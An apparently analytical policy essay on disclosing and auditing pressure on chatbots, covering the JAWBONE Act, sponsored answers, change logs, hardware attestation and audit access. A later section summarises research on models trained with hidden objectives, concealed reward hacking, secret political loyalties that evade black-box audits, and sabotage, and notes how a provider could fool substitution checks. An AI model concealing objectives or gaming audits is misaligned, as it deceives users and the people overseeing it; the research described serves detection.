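The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), which Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Ron Wyden introduced in June, would put duties on officials instead. One reason for the bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), is that government secrecy may keep people from ever learning that an official had their speech suppressed.

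The bill's first part would prohibit federal agencies and employees from coercing or trying to coerce an AI provider into adding, altering or removing information that its system generates, and would let people sue over violations. Because attempts count, a plaintiff wouldn't have to prove that the threat worked, although a federal court would still expect some injury. Plaintiffs could seek damages, and a judge could give them 30 days, which could be extended once, to gather evidence before deciding whether to dismiss the case.

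The bill lists eight factors for identifying coercion. It omits one that courts usually consider, whether the company felt threatened. It adds whether the message led the company to act against its own policies, so a provider's published policy on political answers could become evidence. Another factor is whether the official included a disclaimer that the message had no legal force. Volokh (2025) told the committee that dispelling serious concern about coercion would take considerably more than the disclaimer one federal agency had used.

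The bill's definition of "information" has a potentially serious weakness because it covers only lawful expression that the First Amendment protects. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. If they decided it is not, the right to sue over changes to that output could disappear.

The bill's second part, on record-keeping, has no such limit. It covers any message from a federal official to an AI provider about what its system does or might express, including polite or spoken requests. Agencies would send these records to a central portal at least every 120 days. The White House science office would then publish a searchable summary of each message and identify every request in it, "whether implied or express". Inspectors general would audit the agencies every two years.

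An auditor would still find large gaps in these records:

- **Other officials.** Only federal agencies would have to report, so the portal would miss Missouri's letters to AI companies, pressure from members of Congress and requests from foreign governments.
- **Exempt messages.** Agencies would not have to log messages that fall under the exceptions for lawful investigations, warrants and an agency's own use of a system. If an official ordered the refusals at America.gov, the order could stay out of the portal.
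- **Timing.** A request made in mid-October could stay out of the portal until mid-February, long after an election, and the bill sets no deadline for publishing the summary.
- **Contractors.** The part on lawsuits counts contractors and consultants as employees. The part on the portal refers to a definition in another section, which doesn't contain one.
- **The result.** Nobody would have to record whether the provider complied.

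Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) reports that the committee approved an amended bill 18–10 on September 16. The amendment limited the exception for investigations to those under federal law. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that an Energy Department employee could be sued for asking a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium, because no federal law covers that request. Cruz disagreed with her reading but promised to work with her on how the bill applies to AI.

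Cantwell's objection is weak against the portal, because logging a request doesn't make it unlawful and the bill exempts classified information. It is stronger against the right to sue, because the bill's definition of coercion includes implying that the government might do something unfavorable, and a company could easily read that into a request from a department it depends on. An explicit exception for narrowly defined weapons information would solve most of the problem. Her amendment, which would have removed both AI providers and the portal from the bill, failed 15 to 13.

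The bill puts no reporting duty on companies. The table compares the two approaches.

| | Duty on officials | Duty on companies |
|---|---|---|
| What the record can show | Who asked, and for what | Also whether the provider agreed and what it changed |
| Whose requests it can cover | Those of the government that passes the law | Those of any government, advertiser or owner |
| Reason to leave something out | The official may have broken the law | The company may fear retaliation or embarrassment |
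| First Amendment risk | Low, since a government can make its own staff keep records | Higher, since the law compels a private company to speak |

A legislature that can pass only one disclosure duty should probably start with the one for officials, because it is easier to defend in court. Having both is much better. If both sides had to record each request under the same reference number, anyone comparing the records could notice when one side had left a request out.

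### An ad woven into an answer

Sponsorship is easier to regulate because advertising law already forbids hiding it. Suppose a fictional hotel, the Harbor House, pays a provider for recommendations, and the chatbot tells a user, "For a quiet weekend, I'd choose the Harbor House."

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. A hidden payment for the hotel recommendation fits that description well. In a 2013 letter to search companies, FTC staff asked for clear labels right beside paid results and said that a voice assistant should disclose paid results aloud. By the same logic, a chatbot should disclose the payment in the sentence that recommends the hotel, and a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The letter is only guidance, so the FTC would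 have to bring a deception case to enforce it.

European consumer law is more specific and bans search results that conceal a paid advertisement or a payment for a higher ranking. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to mark each ad as it appears and to identify the advertiser, who paid for the ad, and the main reasons the user is seeing it. That duty is written for online platforms, but the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026.

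The designation will also require OpenAI, from January 2027, to publish a repository of its ads, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They add that ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and that it is unsettled how far the rules apply to those answers.

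An ad repository works better for banner ads than for the chatbot's sponsored hotel recommendation. The law requires the repository to include each ad's content, the advertiser, the payer, the dates, any targeting and the number of people reached. But the model would word its recommendation differently each time, and the hotel would have written none of it. If the provider filed the instruction "recommend the Harbor House when suitable", the repository wouldn't show what users read. The provider could file a few sample sentences instead, but they wouldn't show what the hotel had bought.

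A rule written for chatbots should fill these gaps:

1. **Label the recommendation where it appears**, and name the payer. If a sponsor paid to keep a rival out of the answer, there is no sentence to label, so the label should apply to the whole answer.
2. **Cover every payment that could affect the answer.** This includes affiliate commissions and fees for putting ad text in the model's input, even if nobody told the model to favor the advertiser.
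3. **Make labels travel.** Tools that supply text to AI agents should mark ads in a form that software can read, and agents should pass the mark on. Few of the ads that Pouryousef and colleagues collected from such tools had an explicit label.
4. **Store the instruction and its results.** The repository should hold the exact instruction, a random sample of the answers it affected, and the number of answers that named the sponsor.
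5. **Report training for revenue separately.** If a provider rewards a model for sales, nobody can tell which answers the reward changed, so a label on individual answers won't work. The provider should disclose the reward when it releases the model.

Labels alone would not protect users very well, since people often overlook them in chatbot answers. The stored instructions would probably help more, because an auditor could replay them with and without the sponsor's name.

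### Prompts, specifications and release notes

Most of what providers publish about model changes is voluntary. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the "white genocide" episode in May 2025. Anthropic's documentation includes release notes and the system prompts for its consumer apps, but not those for businesses' own chatbots. In 2025 Willison noted that the published prompts left out the instructions for tools such as web search. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies want their models to behave.

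The usual objection to publishing prompts is that a prompt is weak evidence of how a chatbot will behave. Grok's "MechaHitler" posts and GPT-4o's flattery support this objection, since neither xAI nor OpenAI traced the problem to a line in a current published prompt.

These cases show that a clean prompt doesn't prove that a provider has done nothing wrong. Prompts are still useful, because a suspicious line is good evidence and outsiders can replay old prompts to test what an edit did, as The New York Times did with Grok's. Specifications are weaker evidence, since they describe what the company intends. They are mainly useful to auditors as promises to compare the chatbot's answers against.

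AI companies have become less open overall. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere rate developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, partly because of new questions and newly included companies. IBM scored 95. xAI scored 14 despite publishing Grok's prompts, because the index covers much else, such as training data, computing power and the effects of a model's use.

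A good score would not rule out pressure either, since the index measures what companies disclose, not how their chatbots answer. Its individual entries are more useful to an auditor than the totals. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google gets credit for notifying users about training on their data, but does not disclose which sources of user data trained its flagship model. That matters because user data can change a model's behavior in ways the company didn't plan, as OpenAI found with thumbs-up ratings.

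A mandatory change log should cover every part of the product that can alter answers, including the model, the full system prompt, filters, excluded websites and any adjustment of word probabilities. It should give the time of each change and keep old versions of prompts available.

Providers also shouldn't decide for themselves which changes are too small to mention, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update. A better rule would require the provider to ask its model a fixed set of political and commercial questions before and after each change, and to report any topic on which answers moved by at least, say, 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point shift from a rate of 50 percent takes about 1,600 independent answers before the change and again after it. At the prices in the monitoring budget above, that costs roughly $24 per topic, which is negligible for a large provider.

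### A sample register entry

One public register could hold all three kinds of disclosure. The entry below is based on the invented housing case from the section on causes, and its details are also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | Request received May 2; change made May 4 at 14:10 |
| Requester | Deputy communications director, Ministry of Housing, by email |
| Legal basis | None cited |
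| Change sought | Less criticism of the rent subsidy (full email attached) |
| Action taken | Partly accepted: a new line in the system prompt tells the model to describe the subsidy's benefits first (old and new prompts attached) |
| Topics affected | Housing policy, in all languages, in the consumer app only |
| Measured effect | Answers that criticize the subsidy fell from 128 of 200 to 82 of 200; for transport policy, the control, the figures were 121 and 119 |
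| Reason for any delay | None; published May 11, within the seven-day limit |

The entry separates facts that people often confuse. A lawyer can see from "None cited" that the ministry's request was informal, and can check the attached email for a threat. The measured effect is a fall of 23 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points if the answers are independent. Together with the ministry's own copy of the email, the entry would justify the most confident wording in the scale proposed earlier.

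Refused requests need entries as well. Otherwise the register would record only pressure that worked, and an official who tried five companies and succeeded with one would appear to have made a single request. A sponsor's entry would list the contract as the legal basis and the instruction the sponsor paid for as the change sought. An owner who orders a change outside the company's normal review should also appear as a requester. For a routine update, the provider would write "no outside request", which a later leak or lawsuit could disprove.

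### Objections to compulsory disclosure

**Compelled speech.** The most serious legal obstacle in the United States is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they moderated such content. A federal appeals court held that this probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce those parts of the law. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI startups, likewise warns in *Jawboning Little Tech* that courts might strike down a law compelling companies to disclose "controversial or subjective information" about training.

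A narrower rule could still be lawful under the ruling. Courts are more lenient toward laws that require factual, uncontroversial information about a commercial service. The clearest example is a label on a paid recommendation. The date of a request, the name of the sender and the text of an email are also facts, although a judge might not treat a report about political answers as ordinary commercial disclosure. A rule should never require a provider to say whether its answers are biased or what counts as misinformation.

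The measured effect is the field in the sample entry most open to challenge, because someone has to decide what counts as criticism. A legislature could leave that measurement to outside researchers and require providers to disclose only the dates and prompts the researchers need. Requiring providers to publish prompts could also be challenged, since a provider could argue that its prompt is its editorial policy. Providers may well cite a 2019 case in which another appeals court blocked Maryland from making newspapers' websites publish details about the buyers of political ads.

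**Security.** Publishing the exact wording of a filter against weapons instructions could help people get around it. The register can withhold the wording and still state that the Energy Department requested a filter on uranium enrichment and that the provider added one. Anthropic already partially discloses even highly secret demands, reporting US national security requests for user data a year late and in broad ranges ("0-99" for 2024). Any delay should have a stated reason and an end date so that it doesn't become permanent.

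**Trade secrecy** is a weaker objection to disclosing prompts than to disclosing training methods, because users often extract prompts anyway and two competing companies already publish theirs. A provider could reasonably keep the price of a sponsorship and the formula for a training reward private, but users and auditors need to know the sponsor's name and the behavior that the reward encourages.

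A register of pressure on chatbots need not be as large as Lumen's database, which holds millions of notices. Most of those are copyright complaints, which the register could leave out, along with demands for user data. Wikimedia's 532 requests amount to about three a day. A large chatbot might receive more, but its provider could group identical requests, and software could log prompt edits automatically. Small companies need some relief from the cost of testing every change, but they should still have to record requests, because a16z makes a good case that startups are the least able to refuse an official.

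Some officials will telephone instead once they know that their emails become public. The jawboning bill covers spoken requests, but it relies on "reasonable efforts, including employee self-reporting" to find them and sets no penalty for leaving one out. Requiring companies to report requests too would help, because a call would then stay hidden only if both the government and the company kept quiet about it.

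A rule could also remove much of the reason for officials to call instead of write. It could forbid a provider's staff from acting on a spoken request until the official puts it in writing, and require them to log the call even if no letter follows. The rule would not catch a hint that both sides understood, or a company that guessed what an official wanted and edited the prompt before anyone called. Those edits would still appear in the change log, but marked "no outside request".

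## Checking that disclosures are true

A provider could soften its answers after a phone call from a ministry and still write "no outside request" in its change log. Whether anyone catches the lie depends on what outsiders can see. The table uses the invented housing case from earlier sections.

| Access | False statement it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions | "Our answers on housing have not changed" | Who wanted the change; a slant that appears only in rare conversations |
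| Legally protected researcher access | "The change reached very few users" | Anything outside the data the researchers requested |
| Logs and prompts | "We did not edit the system prompt in May" | Spoken requests; a slant that comes from training |
| Weights and training data | "We never trained the model to favor the ministry" | Prompts, filters and search settings added later |
| Staff testimony | "Nobody outside the company asked for this" | Whatever the witness did not see or remember |

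Logs are most useful if the inspector reads all of them. An inspector who checks which prompt was running at 100 random hours of the year has only about a 17 percent chance of catching an edit that lasted 16 hours, as xAI said Grok's outdated instructions did. Software can compare every stored version instead, but the provider might delete one before the inspection. A rule could require the provider to publish a daily hash of its log, computed from the new entries and the previous day's hash. Changing or deleting an old entry would then change every later hash. The hashes can't reveal an edit that nobody logged, so the inspector also needs the provider's deployment records and, ideally, the ministry's emails.

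### How long an audit stays true

A disclosure can be true when the provider makes it and false a few months later. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested this by having models from five providers decide whether to invest in a startup and how much. Only the founder's name and university varied, to signal gender, origin and educational prestige. Each run used 216 founder profiles, repeating each one 25 times. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, adding five more business pitches in the last round. The audit made 248,400 API calls in total.

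By the second round, providers had retired two of the first round's four models, and a hosting company had withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name. Given identical prompts, it favored founders from elite universities by about €13,000 on average, down from €17,000. It no longer favored French names over white American ones.

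Chance would rarely produce differences this large across all nine effects that Facchini measured (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test. Over the next five weeks, GPT-4.1's results showed no detectable change. The cause of the earlier differences is unknown. According to OpenAI's documentation, infrastructure changes can alter a model's output, but Facchini's 2025 data don't show which model answered, so it is also possible that a different model was substituted.

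Newer models still favored elite founders, sometimes in a different way. Among the startups that DeepSeek's older model funded, those with elite founders got €30,435 more than the others. That gap fell to €9,403 with its successor, but the gap in how often the two groups got any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. Similarly, a provider that had to report only refusal rates could lower them while making its answers more favorable to a sponsor.

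Facchini also examined 43 passages from the companies' policies, documentation and contracts. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same or that the company would announce changes.

| Company | Stated minimum notice before retiring a standard model | Notice given in the cases studied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
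| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement among the models studied |
| Together AI (hosting DeepSeek) | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is known |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Companies can also keep a model's name available but send requests for it to a different model. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this change in its changelog but does not indicate it in the responses.

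Facchini proposes auditing successive models and labeling every response with a record of the model that produced it. A retirement notice, a redirect or a changed identifier would trigger a new audit. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, by contrast, accepts an audit for up to a year. Auditing successive models works best for biases that persist from one model to the next. Covert pressure may affect one product for a few days, so version records and quick re-audits matter more for detecting it.

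A version record is still an unverified claim by the provider. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, while the model name in its responses stayed the same. Facchini repeated the run only once, so the increase may be noise, but auditors who retest only when the name changes would not have checked for it.

### Proving which model and prompt produced an answer

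*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a customer could catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Classifiers trained to tell a model's answers from a compressed copy's did no better than guessing. Model equality testing sometimes detected compressed copies of larger models, but not when the copy supplied only a fifth of the answers. A provider could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Log probabilities were more informative, but they varied with software and hardware, and a provider can stop supplying them.

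Cai and colleagues concluded that secure hardware offers the most robust protection. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the main component, a trusted execution environment, which is an area of a processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes how such hardware can tie an answer to a particular model and system prompt. A check would work roughly like this:

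1. The processor loads the model and system prompt into the protected area and computes a hash of each.
2. The auditor sends a question with a random number, which prevents the provider from reusing an old record.
3. The processor returns the answer with a signed record, in simplified form: Sign[hash(model), hash(prompt), hash(question), hash(answer), random number].
4. The auditor verifies the signature using the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hashes with those the provider has published.

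If the provider had secretly added a line about the rent subsidy, the prompt's hash would no longer match. An unchanged hash shows that the prompt is the same, so the provider wouldn't have to reveal a confidential prompt. *Attestable Audits* (2025) extends the idea by tying an audit's result to the model's hash. A user could then check that the model answering had passed the audit, and the result would not carry over to a replacement model.

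The extra computing is manageable. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip, protection reduced its output by 15 percent when the model handled one request at a time and by less than 3 percent when it handled 64 at once. Adoption is the bigger obstacle. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon sell secure computing, but their main services for running AI models don't offer this proof through the API.

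The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The record covers only what runs inside the protected area, so a search index or filter outside it could still change the answer. Signed records without secure hardware prove less. *AEX* (2026) proposes such a system and states that the system can't rule out hidden prompts or retrieval, or prove which weights produced an answer.

Even a perfect record wouldn't show whether a provider had trained its model to favor someone, because a hash identifies a file but doesn't reveal what the file does. If the provider trained a slant into the model before publishing the hash, the model's answers could still be slanted even though all the signatures were valid.

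### Searching for a hidden objective

The best-known test of whether auditors can find such training is a 2025 Anthropic exercise described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it didn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and not to admit doing so. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

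Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this.

| Team | Access | Total researcher-hours | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but only questioned the model | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Questions only | More than 70 | No |

The third team's success suggests the training data mattered more than the weights. That team found the invented documents by searching the data for names from a training example, and was about to search for phrases the model had produced when questioned. The fourth team identified fewer than 15 percent of the model's trained behaviors.

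Only four teams took part, and they differed in size, so their hours don't reliably show which method is fastest. The task was also unusually easy for anyone with the data, because the documents described the errors explicitly. A real provider's files might contain only thousands of slightly favorable answers about a sponsor, with no document explaining why.

Questioning a model worked less well in newer experiments. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage violence or sabotage that would help one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70 percent of suitable conversations and almost never for other politicians. Five standard questioning methods found nothing unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about. Even then, no method succeeded more than 17 percent of the time.

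This is another reason to ask about everyone with a motive to influence the answers. A broad slant in ordinary answers should be easier to find than this deliberately narrow one.

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate 100 conversations from each training set for signs of trouble. It picked out planted examples even when they made up only 3 percent of the data, though less precisely. Finding rarer examples would take a much larger sample. In Marks and colleagues' exercise, the invented documents made up 0.01 percent of the main training collection, so a random sample of 100 would have had about a 1 percent chance of including one.

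Access to a model's internal workings doesn't always help. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and had an AI agent investigate them. With ordinary chat and ten guesses per model, the agent identified the behavior 35.5 percent of the time. A tool that generated many varied prompts raised this to 58 percent, more than any tool for inspecting the model's internals did. Most of the gain disappeared for models that had learned the behavior from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing.

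People still need to read the transcripts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher audited five models, three of which sabotaged Anthropic's work. With the help of an automated auditor, the researcher classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear evidence in individual transcripts got lost among thousands of others. None of the models had been trained to conceal the sabotage, so this was a fairly easy test. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a public copy of the 2025 model, which groups can use to practice on a harder test.

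### Researchers' right to data in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a right to data from the largest platforms and search engines. Researchers approved by regulators can request internal data to study systemic risks, including effects on elections and civic discourse. Other qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofits, can collect publicly accessible data from these services. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using approved access to study whether Google's AI Overviews reduce visits to news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

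Once these rights extend to ChatGPT in January 2027, OpenAI might argue that researchers can't use them to study answers written without a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine reply that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They also note that the Commission's designation doesn't appear to separate chat from search.

Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports the Commission's view that the law can also apply to AI models built into a service it has already designated. Grok, which is part of X, was already under investigation when The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) appeared. Companies that break the law face fines of up to 6 percent of global revenue. A company whose standalone chatbot hasn't been designated does not have to give researchers this access.

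The right to public data is less useful for chatbots than for social media, because most conversations are private. To check a change log, researchers would need approved access to old prompts and records of edits. The company could ask the regulator to narrow the researchers' request to protect trade secrets, and it is uncertain how regulators would decide.

### Protection for auditors and whistleblowers

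American researchers have no comparable right to data, and a company's terms may forbid the automated questions an audit needs. In 2020 a federal court held that breaking a website's terms to test for discrimination was not in itself a crime under the main computer-hacking law, and the Supreme Court narrowed that law further in 2021. The Justice Department's 2022 policy against prosecuting good-faith researchers applies to work on security flaws, so it does not cover audits for slanted answers. A company can also sue for breach of contract or close researchers' accounts, as Meta did in 2021 to a New York University team studying political ads.

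European researchers have somewhat better protection. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A law on chatbot audits could go further and bar providers from suing or suspending auditors who protect users' privacy and stay within a question limit. Auditors could register their test accounts with a neutral body. They shouldn't have to register them with the provider, because it could then give those accounts honest answers and everyone else slanted ones.

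Whistleblower laws protect some of the employees who could expose a false log entry. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects safety staff who report violations of that law or catastrophic dangers, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A softened answer about rent subsidies falls far below that threshold. The state's general whistleblower law is more useful because it protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of any law. It would probably cover a report to the authorities about secretly paid recommendations, but perhaps not a report that a ministry had politely asked the company to soften an answer.

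The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, including consumer protection, and since August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act. An employer that punishes a whistleblower has to prove that the punishment wasn't retaliation. Employees who go to the press are protected only in limited circumstances, for instance if they reported to the authorities first and nobody acted.

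In both places, a disclosure rule would also widen whistleblower protection if legislators wrote it to do so. If it were illegal to falsely state "no outside request", an employee who reported the false statement would be reporting a violation, even if the request itself was lawful.

### When the auditor works for the government

Inspectors need power over a provider to obtain its records, and a government could use the same power to change its chatbot's answers. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that all the US institutions now able to evaluate frontier models for the government belong to the executive branch. These agencies have good reason to check models for loyalty to a foreign state or to the developer, but less reason to check for loyalty to the president.

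The foundation proposes an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, or in a new body outside the president's control. The evaluator would test the models that government offices use, report to Congress and publish what it could. The foundation argues that companies might welcome this, because they could tell an official that they couldn't insert a hidden loyalty without being detected. Audits often miss hidden behaviors, so companies can't honestly say that yet. Congress isn't neutral either, as the House Republicans' demands for developers' records showed.

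| Auditor | Main advantage | How pressure could enter | Best safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | Can see classified uses | The agency's superiors also control contracts and licenses | Keep it separate from purchasing and enforcement |
| Body reporting to the legislature | Independent of the president | Party leaders choose its targets | Fixed terms for its leaders, and a published schedule of audits |
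| Private firm paid by the provider, as under the EU law | Has the staff for yearly inspections | The firm wants to keep its client | Let a regulator assign the firm and rotate it |
| University or nonprofit | Can publish freely | Funders, or a provider that threatens to withdraw access | A legal right to data, and disclosure of funding |

An auditor's mandate matters as much as its employer. A government auditor who grades answers for neutrality can push a provider toward the auditor's own idea of neutral. There is much less room for this if the auditor checks only whether the prompt changed on the stated date and whether the log includes every request. The law should therefore limit government auditors to factual checks like these and leave judgments about slant to outside researchers who publish their questions. The public register should also include auditors' messages to providers, because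 an inspector's suggestion is also a government request.
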